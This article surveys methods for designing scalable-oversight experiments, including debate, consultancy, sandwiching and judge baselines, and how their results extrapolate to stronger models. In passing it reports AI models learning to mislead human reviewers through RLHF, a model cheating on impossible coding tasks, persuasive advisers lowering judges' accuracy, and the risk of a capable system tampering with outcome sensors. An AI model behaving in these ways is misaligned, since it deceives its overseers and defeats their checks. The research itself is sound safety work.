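# Designing oversight experiments whose results extrapolate to harder tasks and stronger models

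## What is an oversight experiment, and what should its result predict?

An oversight experiment tests whether a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, can tell good answers from bad ones when a stronger AI system supplies them. The experimenters know the correct answers but hide them from the judge, so they can count how often the judge is right. These experiments matter because developers train AI models largely by rewarding output that an evaluator approves of, and this method fails once the evaluator can no longer tell good output from bad. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor is less able than the system.

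The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) treated it as a problem of limited time, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. A user who spent hours inspecting the office could judge the robot's work well, but nobody has hours to spare for every training example, so training relies on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) focused on limited ability. It considered systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, in which case giving the supervisors more time may do little to help.

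### A reviewer and a program

Code review is a good example, because someone must approve or reject a program they could not have written. This is already common. Fortune (2026), for instance, quoted an engineer who had submitted 22 sets of code changes in a day, all written entirely by the AI model Claude.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge whether programs written by a language model were correct. The students saw the problem each program was meant to solve and had ten minutes to decide, during which they could write and run their own tests. Each pairing of problem and program is an *item*, the student is the *judge*, and the *ground truth* is whether the program passes a benchmark's tests, which average 34 per problem. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong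 programs written by the study's initial model, so their true negative rate, the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, was about 70%.

AI reviewers now do the same job, and they make mistakes too. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches (proposed bug fixes) for the web framework Django at three levels of effort. AI agents had written the patches, all of which passed the usual tests. Most of the evidence that 55 were wrong came from stricter tests that the reviewers never saw. Across the nine settings combined, the reviewers accepted 91% of correct patches (their true positive rate) but rejected only 41% of wrong ones. Even the most careful setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The largest model was probably more able than many of the agents whose work it reviewed, so review can go badly even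 when the reviewer is not less able than the author.

The ground truth in the same study was uncertain. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels when they rechecked them against written rules. For 32 of the 55 patches they finally counted as wrong, the bug report may not require the behavior that the failing test checks. Ground truth in an oversight experiment is the best answer the experimenters could get, and getting that answer takes a lot of work on hard items.

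### Critique, consultancy and debate

These reviewers had tools but no adviser. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which an adviser helps a judge evaluate an answer. In *critique*, an AI system points out flaws in the answer and the judge decides whether they are real. In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for one answer. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes a version in which the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise, so a judge who guesses scores 50%. Michael treats this version as a stand-in for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the standard training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. In *open consultancy*, the system chooses which answer to argue for.

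*Debate* sets two AI systems against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrived at the method in *AI safety via debate* by asking what supervision requires as tasks get harder. If people can do a task, a system can learn from their demonstrations. If they cannot do it but can recognize success, as with a robot's backflip, the system can learn from their ratings. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for people to find, so a system has to point it out. But the criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to it.

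In debate, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

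Their argument that debate could let a judge settle much harder questions comes from complexity theory. It models the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. H alone can settle the questions in the class P. If one system can give H a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when some x makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x), and this covers the larger class NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x makes H accept whatever the reply. With perfect play on both sides and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, the same weak judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in long games and counting exponentially large collections.

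For example, a judge can use a debate to check a claim about how many primes there are below an enormous number. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts is also false, and the opponent picks a false one. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After n halvings, a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false total with some addition and one easy test, even though it could never count the primes itself.

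The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs on the last step. If trained models and human judges behaved this way, a judge with limited ability could still help settle very difficult questions. Experiments have to measure how far real debates fall short of these assumptions.

### Sandwiching

Nobody had a standard way to set up such a test until 2021, when Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The experimenter picks a task at which the model does better than one group of people and worse than another, then looks for a procedure that lets the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to get equally good performance from the model by some other process. In another, people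 who know only English and have a French dictionary take the place of fluent translators.

The experts must not take part until the end. Replying to comments on the essay, Cotra agreed that no data from the experts should enter the training process, because the novices represent a future overseer who will have no experts to consult. Bowman and colleagues describe the full design as two loops. In the inner loop, the novices work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. In the outer loop, the experts check whether the novices were right, and the researchers revise the technique. The aim is a technique reliable enough that the inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, without an outer loop.

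Bowman and colleagues also ran the first small experiment of this kind, in a relaxed form. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced live experts. The two tasks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that run up to professional level, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. For QuALITY, a five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story, while the model had the full text. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant, far weaker than 2026 assistants.

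| Accuracy (%) in Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model outscored both people alone and the model alone on both tasks. They cannot have just copied the model's answers, because that would have left them near the model's own score. According to their notes, some asked about each answer choice separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the model stayed consistent. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up.

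The study has several limitations, most of which Bowman and colleagues list. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a truly superior system would. The table leaves out one participant per task because those two people scored 84% and 89% without help, above the model's best score, and testing a judge who can answer unaided reveals little about oversight. Even on the 84 MMLU questions where the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong about one time in five. Later experiments replaced free conversation with structured protocols. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

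### Three extrapolations

These experiments all need known answers, but the situations that make oversight worth studying have none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can directly measure how well performance carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. There is also no track record to consult, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

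Researchers bridge the gap with an inference that Michael states openly. If a protocol lifts a non-expert to expert performance, that is evidence that it would lift an expert to reliable superhuman performance. In the second case, the judge is better, the overseen system is stronger, the questions are harder, and there is no answer key. Cotra similarly assumed that techniques which work in sandwiching experiments stand a good chance of "just continuing to work" on models more capable than the experts, provided that similar tools had worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. Bowman and colleagues tested one technique on two tasks with people of roughly the same ability. Changing one factor at a time helps show what such a result predicts.

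One kind of extrapolation is to harder items, with the same judge, overseen system and protocol. For example, a reviewer who copes with twenty-line fixes might have to review the redesign of a whole module. An average over a mixed set of questions is not enough to forecast the result. The model's help added 18 points on MMLU, but that could mean 36 points on the easier half of the questions and nothing on the harder half, or the reverse, and the two cases imply opposite forecasts. An experiment that supports extrapolation to harder items therefore needs items spread along a scale of difficulty, and that scale must be set without looking at the judge's verdicts to avoid circularity. It also needs the judge's accuracy with and without the protocol at each level, and a forecast for a set of harder items that were not used to fit the trend. Even then, the overseen system may behave differently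 when the work gets hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time.

Extrapolating to stronger models is a separate problem from extrapolating to harder tasks, because the overseen model can change while the items stay the same. Wen and colleagues compared a model with a version they had trained further with RLHF, using a reward for passing only the two simplest tests. The students reviewed programs from both without knowing which version had written them. The further-trained version was barely more often correct, yet on problems where both versions failed, students accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, against 29.6% for the initial version. The model had become more convincing, though the problems were no harder and the reviewers no worse, and its task score would not have revealed the change. To extrapolate to stronger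 models, an experiment has to include several overseen systems of measured ability, all trained or instructed to win the judge over, and test them with the same judges on the same items. It should then predict the result for a system stronger than any in the fit. There is reason to expect a decline in success, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four games in which every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

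Tasks without ground truth lie on neither scale. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Judging a software patch is mostly crisp, because tests can settle most disputes about it. Deciding whether a body of safety research justifies releasing a new model is fuzzy, and people's judgment about it, including experts', may be wrong in systematic ways. A sandwiching experiment on such a task therefore can't rely on experts to grade the answers. A safety assessment also combines many uncertain findings that may share the same mistake, whereas a debate about primes narrows to one checkable fact. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine such findings, and a high score on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a protocol can do so.

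Support for this last extrapolation can only be indirect, and its strength depends mostly on the choice of stand-in tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds. One is fuzzy tasks that specialists find easy to judge and others do not. The other is research finished after the model's training data ends, so that the outcome is known but the model cannot have memorized it. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute asks for realistic stand-ins on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. A convincing result would show one unchanged protocol working across several such tasks, with the truth established differently in each. Evidence from related work is discouraging so far. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress-tested training methods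 meant for tasks beyond human supervision and found none that reliably handled all three of their challenges.

Cotra offers three checks that don't require an expert more capable than the model. The first gives novices and experts the same assistance and tests whether the models they train behave alike, as they should if the protocol works. Agreement is weak evidence when both groups rely on the same assistant, because they can inherit the same error. The second uses hindsight. For example, a model trained on human feedback to pick stocks can be compared a year later with one trained on actual market results. Cotra would use hindsight only during research, because a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that record the outcome. The third, more speculative check is to build interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and use them to find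 out why it makes its decisions. Cotra suggests developing these tools on AlphaGoZero, a program that plays Go better than any person, and seeing whether professional players can learn anything new from it.

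## What happens when the judge can answer the question without help?

A judge who already knows the answer to a question will usually get it right whatever the advisers say. Such questions raise every protocol's score and reveal little about how the judge would handle questions beyond its ability. They are hard to avoid because experimenters need questions with known answers, and the judge can often answer those too.

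### How easy questions hide a protocol's effect

Suppose a judge solves a share s of two-choice questions without help and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy without help, called the judge-alone baseline, is s + (1 − s) × 0.5. If a protocol changes its accuracy on the unsolved questions from 0.5 to g and doesn't affect the solved ones, total accuracy becomes s + (1 − s)g, so the protocol appears to add (1 − s)(g − 0.5).

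| Share solved alone (s) | Accuracy with no protocol | Helpful protocol (g = 70%) | Harmful protocol (g = 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 85% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 76% | 56% |
| 0% | 50% | 70% | 45% |

When s is 80%, the helpful protocol raises accuracy by only four points and the harmful one lowers it by one. An experimenter who ran only the harmful protocol and saw 89% accuracy might well call it a success, even though it does worse than chance on the questions the judge can't answer alone.

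Trends in accuracy across difficulty levels also mislead. As s falls from 80% to zero, the helpful protocol's total accuracy drops from 94% to 70% and its gain over the baseline grows from 4 points to 20, even though it has the same effect on every unsolved question. Extrapolating either trend to harder questions would mostly mean extrapolating the change in s.

Diluted effects also take larger samples to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an experiment needs about 700 judgments with the protocol and 700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 90% to 94% at the 5% significance level. Detecting the rise from 60% to 76% takes about 130 of each. Detecting the harmful protocol's drop from 90% to 89% would take nearly 15,000 of each.

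Protocols can also lower accuracy on the solved questions, since a persuasive adviser may talk the judge out of a right answer. If s is 80%, and a protocol raises accuracy on the unsolved questions to 70% but lowers it on the solved ones from 100% to 95%, the total is 76 + 14 = 90%. That is the same as with no protocol, even though the protocol helped on the unsolved questions.

The same arithmetic can be reversed to get a rough estimate of s, the share of questions the judge can answer without help, from published totals. If c is the accuracy expected from guessing and p is the judge-alone baseline, then s = (p − c)/(1 − c). In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people working alone scored 57.2% on MMLU's four-choice questions, so s is about 43%. If they still answered that 43% correctly with the model's help, their assisted score of 75.4% means they got about 57% of the remaining questions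 right, up from the 25% expected from guessing. The 18-point gain in the total would then correspond to a 32-point gain on the questions where people needed help.

Real judges half-know some answers and are confidently wrong about others, which can make them less accurate than guessing. Item response theory accounts for partial knowledge by modeling each judge's probability of answering correctly as a smooth function of the question's difficulty.

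### Does judging depend on solving?

Easy questions would distort results less if judging were a separate skill from solving, as it sometimes is. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. On a task like that, the judge could be perfect even if s were zero. But if judges mostly evaluate an answer by working out their own, their accuracy will fall sharply as s does.

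Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this by having language models both answer questions and grade other models' answers. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark and wrote 160 new ones on business and finance. Six models answered every question. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each response against a human-written reference answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. In one task, they had to pick the correct response from a pair in which only one was correct.

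The table shows how well each judge agreed with the analysts on that task, measured by Cohen's κ. A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. When the two options are equally likely to be right, κ is twice the accuracy minus one, so 0.78 corresponds to 89% correct and 0.30 to 65%. "Solved" and "missed" indicate whether the judge had answered the question correctly on its own.

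| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own reference | Solved, human reference | Missed, no reference | Missed, own reference | Missed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
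| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse on the questions it had missed, and Phi 4 did slightly worse than chance on them. Giving a judge its own answer as a reference raised agreement when that answer was right. Agreement fell for four of the five judges when the answer was wrong, and stayed the same for Phi 4.

The questions a judge misses are also harder, and responses to them may contain subtler mistakes. So the gap between solved and missed questions doesn't prove that failing to solve a question causes bad judgment. The human-written references are better evidence, because they change the information the judge has while the question and the responses stay the same. GPT-4o's agreement on missed questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 with a human reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model, reached 0.63 with one, well above GPT-4o's agreement when it used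 its own answer.

A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none, because judges rejected correct responses that disagreed with it. A completely unrelated reference did not have this effect. In an oversight protocol, the adviser's answer works much like a reference, except that nobody can confirm it is correct.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of AI judges on tasks that involve calling software tools, reports that giving judges the correct answer sometimes made their verdicts worse. Without the correct answer, every judge was between 77% and 82% accurate on the hard queries, regardless of size.

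*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a finer scale of difficulty and separated the two ways a judge can err. The study used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Fifteen models each attempted every problem 64 times, and their average success rate on a problem measured its difficulty. The same models then judged a sample of the responses, writing out their reasoning before each verdict.

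As problems got harder, the judges rejected more of the correct responses, so the true positive rate fell. The true negative rate showed no consistent trend. This is partly because the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Suppose a judge correctly solves a share q of problems and accepts only responses that match its own answer. Its true positive rate is then q, which falls with difficulty. It still rejects most wrong responses, because two wrong answers seldom coincide when many answers are possible. Zhou and colleagues had another model check GPT-4o's verdicts for errors in GPT-4o's own solutions. On hard problems, it found such errors in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections, which leaves about three-fifths that this mechanism doesn't explain.

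A judge that compares responses with its own answer could also score below chance. On hard natural-language problems, which were mostly multiple choice, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) fell below 50%. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer would produce this result because it rejects every correct response and accepts any response that repeats its error.

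Wrong responses were harder to catch when stronger models wrote them. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop can't be explained by one model having easier problems. Weak models' wrong solutions more often contradicted themselves, contained arithmetic errors or gave no final answer, and a judge can spot such flaws without solving the problem. An experiment that uses a weak model to write the solutions may therefore make it look as though judges can evaluate work beyond their ability.

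Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems also judged better, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they split the problems by difficulty, it was nearly linear only at medium difficulty. On easy problems, judging accuracy climbed steeply once the judge's own success rate passed about 90%. On hard problems, it leveled off near 65% in mathematics after some early gains and was flat throughout in the other two subjects. Their summary differs from these detailed results, describing the relationship as flat on easy problems and limited by a threshold on hard ones. Both descriptions imply that a more capable judge helps only to a limited extent on hard problems.

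Most of these judges were standard models that do not reason at length before answering. When Zhou and colleagues tried two that do, the true positive rate still fell as problems got harder, but so did the true negative rate.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used much harder material in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 recent, mostly open-ended problems from mathematics competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or lacked proper justification.

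On this material, the weaker judges accepted almost everything. Judging from its published scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. The judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard mathematics problems, which fits the earlier results. But they made the opposite error from Zhou and colleagues' judges, which rejected correct answers when problems got hard.

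The form of the answers probably explains much of this. A judge can compare a short final answer with its own and reject it if they differ. It can't do this with a proof, so it accepts a step when it can't find the flaw. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* also came from strong models, and the two studies agree about the effect of that. The three models that wrote the solutions also served as judges, and all three found mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, easiest to catch. The AI code reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested also tended to accept what they reviewed.

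Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models judge its own solutions. On most problems, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They find this encouraging because it suggests a judge may not need to be as able as the author.

The comparison sets a low bar, though. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. Suppose half the steps are correct, and another judge accepts 95% of those but rejects only 20% of the wrong ones. It judges 57.5% of steps correctly, which beats the solve rate of 50%, but it misses 80% of the errors.

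Krumdick et al., Zhou et al. and Pandit et al. all found that judging ability tends to rise with solving ability, although the link weakens on hard problems. None showed that a judge must be able to solve a problem to judge answers to it well. They also did not test oversight protocols, since their judges had no adviser to point out errors.

A few checked answers can't fully make up for a weak judge either. A researcher might estimate the judge's bias on a small set of questions with known answers, then correct its verdicts on the rest. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025), when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

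### Asking the judge before the debate

Experimenters can separate a protocol's effect from what the judge already knew by asking the judge for an answer before the protocol starts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) did this with 507 people and several AI models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft.

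Each judge first chose between two general claims, for instance that engineers have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the basic debate condition, they read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each specific statement, and chose again. Roughly half the judges in that condition began with the false general belief, so the debate could make judges less accurate as well as more accurate.

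Among the 45 judges who began with the false belief, debate raised accuracy on the specific statements from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among the 47 who began with the true one, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The combined gain was statistically significant, but neither group's gain was on its own. Consultancy, tested on 80 other people, left accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but raised average confidence from 57 to 73.

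Some of the improvement in the first group might have happened without a debate. People who score 20% and then reconsider, partly by guessing, will drift up toward 50%. No condition had judges simply answer twice, so the study can't rule this out. Such drift would not explain the second group's rise, which was away from 50%, but that rise was a net change of only four people.

The AI judges knew much more to begin with. Without any instructions about what to believe, the five proprietary models started at between 85% and 93% accuracy. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate, from 84.8% to 90.4%. By the arithmetic above, a judge that scores 84.8% on two-choice questions is guessing on about 30% of them. GPT-5.2's gain of under 6 points could therefore mean its accuracy on those questions rose from 50% to 68%, which would be similar to the human judges' gain of 16 points. The researchers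 also point out that the models' high starting scores left little room to improve.

However, a high starting score can't explain why some models' scores fell. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also planted true or false general beliefs in the AI judges' instructions so that some judges would start out wrong. Under debate, Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. Reporting results separately for judges who start right and judges who start wrong can therefore reveal large changes that an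 average hides. However, a planted belief is a poor imitation of ignorance, because a model that sticks to a false belief may only be following its instructions.

Asking judges for an answer before they read the debate may also change the result. They may defend the answer they just gave, or read the debate more carefully because they have already thought about the question. Experimenters can avoid both problems by measuring the baseline on a separate group, but then they can't see which individuals changed their minds.

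### Choosing questions the judge missed

Testing a protocol only on the questions the judge got wrong alone creates a false gain. Suppose a judge who knows nothing guesses on 100 two-choice questions and gets about 50 right. If researchers then ask the judge only the 50 missed questions again, the judge will get about 25 right. Accuracy on those questions has risen from 0% to about 50% without any protocol. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select results for being bad, some of those results were due to bad luck, so they tend to improve when the test is repeated.

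The size of the false gain depends on how the judge's uncertainty is spread across questions. If pᵢ is the judge's chance of getting question i right, its expected accuracy on a retest of the missed questions is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ(1 − pᵢ). A judge who knows 80% of the answers and has a 50% chance on the rest scores 90% overall and gets half of its misses right on the retest. A judge with a 90% chance on every question has the same overall score but gets 90% of its misses right on the retest. Accuracy falls on the questions a judge first got right. For the first judge, it drops from 100% to about 94%, even though no protocol was used.

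The same selection would badly distort the human results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. These counts are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 |
| Right before the protocol | 41 | 38 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Right after the protocol | 39 | 53 |
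| Share of initially wrong judges who became right | 41% | 35% |

Consultancy changed many answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and slightly fewer judges were right afterwards than before. A researcher who kept only the judges who were wrong at first would still conclude that consultancy worked better than debate, because it corrected 41% of those judges, while debate corrected 35%.

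To avoid the false gain, researchers can use one set of judge-alone answers to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure the baseline on them. The guessing judge's accuracy on the chosen questions is 0% in the first set, because the researcher chose questions it got wrong, and about 50% in the second. If the judge then reaches 70% with a protocol, the protocol has added about 20 points, whereas using the first set as the baseline would give a gain of 70.

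Human judges remember questions, so the fresh answers should come from other people of similar ability. AI judges can start each run with no memory of the last, but researchers often set them to give their most likely answer every time, as the October 2026 study did with its proprietary models. The judge then tends to miss the same questions on an identical retest, which makes a baseline of 0% look reliable. But if the model's top two answers were almost equally likely, a longer prompt or a different order of options may change its answer, whatever the debaters argue. Repeated runs with varied wording and shuffled options give a better estimate of how well the judge can answer without help.

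The questions a judge misses are also more likely to have errors in the answer key. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 two-choice questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that the judge knows 80% of the true answers and guesses on the rest. It misses about 97 of the 970 sound questions. On the 30 faulty ones, it gives the true answer about 27 times, and those answers are scored as misses. Faulty questions therefore make up 3% of the original set but about 22% of the misses.

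Requiring the judge to miss a question repeatedly makes this worse. After five runs, the judge has missed only about 6 sound questions every time, along with 24 faulty ones. A protocol that led judges to the truth would be scored as failing on most of that set. Answer keys can be much worse than this example assumes. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 model-written reference answers they took from MT-Bench and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave an area of zero for a triangle whose area is 3.

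A safer rule is to keep questions on which the judge's accuracy over repeated runs is close to chance. Experts can then examine the questions on which it scores far below chance. Some will reflect a common misconception and may well be worth including in an oversight experiment, and others will have an incorrect answer key.

Researchers can also keep every question and report results separately for several bands of judge-alone accuracy. This shows both whether a protocol helps judges on questions they didn't know and whether it confuses them on questions they had right. The baseline in each band should still come from different runs than those used to sort the questions. The hardest band matters most for extrapolation, but it may be small. If the judge can solve 80% of 200 questions without help, only 40 remain, and a score of 70% on those has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.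 Adding harder questions would narrow that margin. Hiding a text or a tool from the judge would also leave more questions unsolved, but it may create a different kind of gap from the one that matters.

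## Which baseline and which score show what a protocol adds?

A protocol's effect is the difference between the judge's score with it and the score without it. Researchers have to choose the baseline, in which the judge might get no help, hear a single adviser, or adopt the stronger model's answer. They also have to choose how to score the verdicts. These choices can change the apparent size of an effect severalfold, and sometimes determine whether any effect appears.

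### The judge alone and the assigned consultant

Comparing a protocol with the judge alone measures everything the protocol supplies, including facts the judge didn't have. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the advisers and four models as judges on nine tasks. On tasks where only the advisers could see a source article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than alone. Giving the judge the article worked better still. On text tasks where the judge could see everything the advisers could, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone.

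In the same study, debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a much easier baseline to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer in half the runs. If the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong, accuracy on two-choice questions is ½a + ½(1 − b). A consultant persuasive enough to make a and b both equal 1 brings accuracy down to 50%, however much the judge knew beforehand. Debate could then win just by lowering the judge's accuracy less. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that such a win mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

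*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. People judged claims about COVID-19, and debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream prior beliefs, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Debate raised these judges' accuracy by only 6.9 points, and most of the remaining difference came from a 7.5-point drop under consultancy.

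With an even split, a judge who believes everything the consultant says does no better than guessing. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, that judge would score 90%, which would leave little room to see whether a protocol helps. The even split therefore suits an experiment on how best to present arguments to a judge. But such an experiment doesn't show that debate is the best use of an untrusted adviser, since nobody seeking an answer would make the adviser argue for a random side.

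### Letting the consultant choose its side

Open consultancy is a more realistic alternative. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, credit the idea to Roger (2024). In Roger's version, developers train the consultant to pick a side and defend it, rewarding it for convincing the judge.

The case for this is that letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for can favor the truth. A consultant trained only to convince will choose the true answer whenever its best argument for that answer would be more convincing than its best argument for the false one, even if it has other aims. The experimenter then takes the consultant's choice as the final answer.

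Open consultancy might beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose arguments for the truth are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one argument varies widely and unpredictably. In a debate, the judge compares two such reactions, so the truth wins only a little more than half the time. A consultant that can't predict this variation does best by always choosing the side whose arguments are more convincing on average, which is the true one. It can also work through a long calculation before choosing a side, whereas a debater with an assigned side has little reason to show a calculation that might support the other side.

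The weak point is the assumption that t is greater than f. A judge who knows little mathematics may find a bogus proof that √3 is rational just as convincing as a sound proof that it isn't, and may notice the flaw only when an opponent points it out. If the false argument is more convincing, open consultancy gives the wrong answer every time, while a random side would be right half the time.

Experiments have mostly used a weaker version of this baseline. Recchia and colleagues note that, like Kenton and colleagues, they left out the training that Roger considered important for a strong baseline. The weaker version has still been hard to beat. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, the consultant's preferred answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. Judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it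 was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent helped judges catch the consultant's errors but also made them reject more of its correct answers, and overall accuracy did not improve.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more favorable to debate. Its main baseline was open consultancy on programming and logic problems, and its debates added a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed solution. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, and had no effect on the other two. The gain depended partly on the baseline's wording. On one pairing, it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt, because consultancy scores rose while debate scores barely changed.

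On the three successful pairings, the judge's score under debate also came within 3 points of the critic's own score, so using the critic's verdict alone would have worked about as well. Transcript reviews suggest that these judges usually checked the critic's claims for themselves, but the scores alone don't show whether they checked the claims or copied the verdict.

### Adopting the stronger model's answer

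Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case of copying, an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust. The model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it, so the judge is exactly as accurate as the model. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time.

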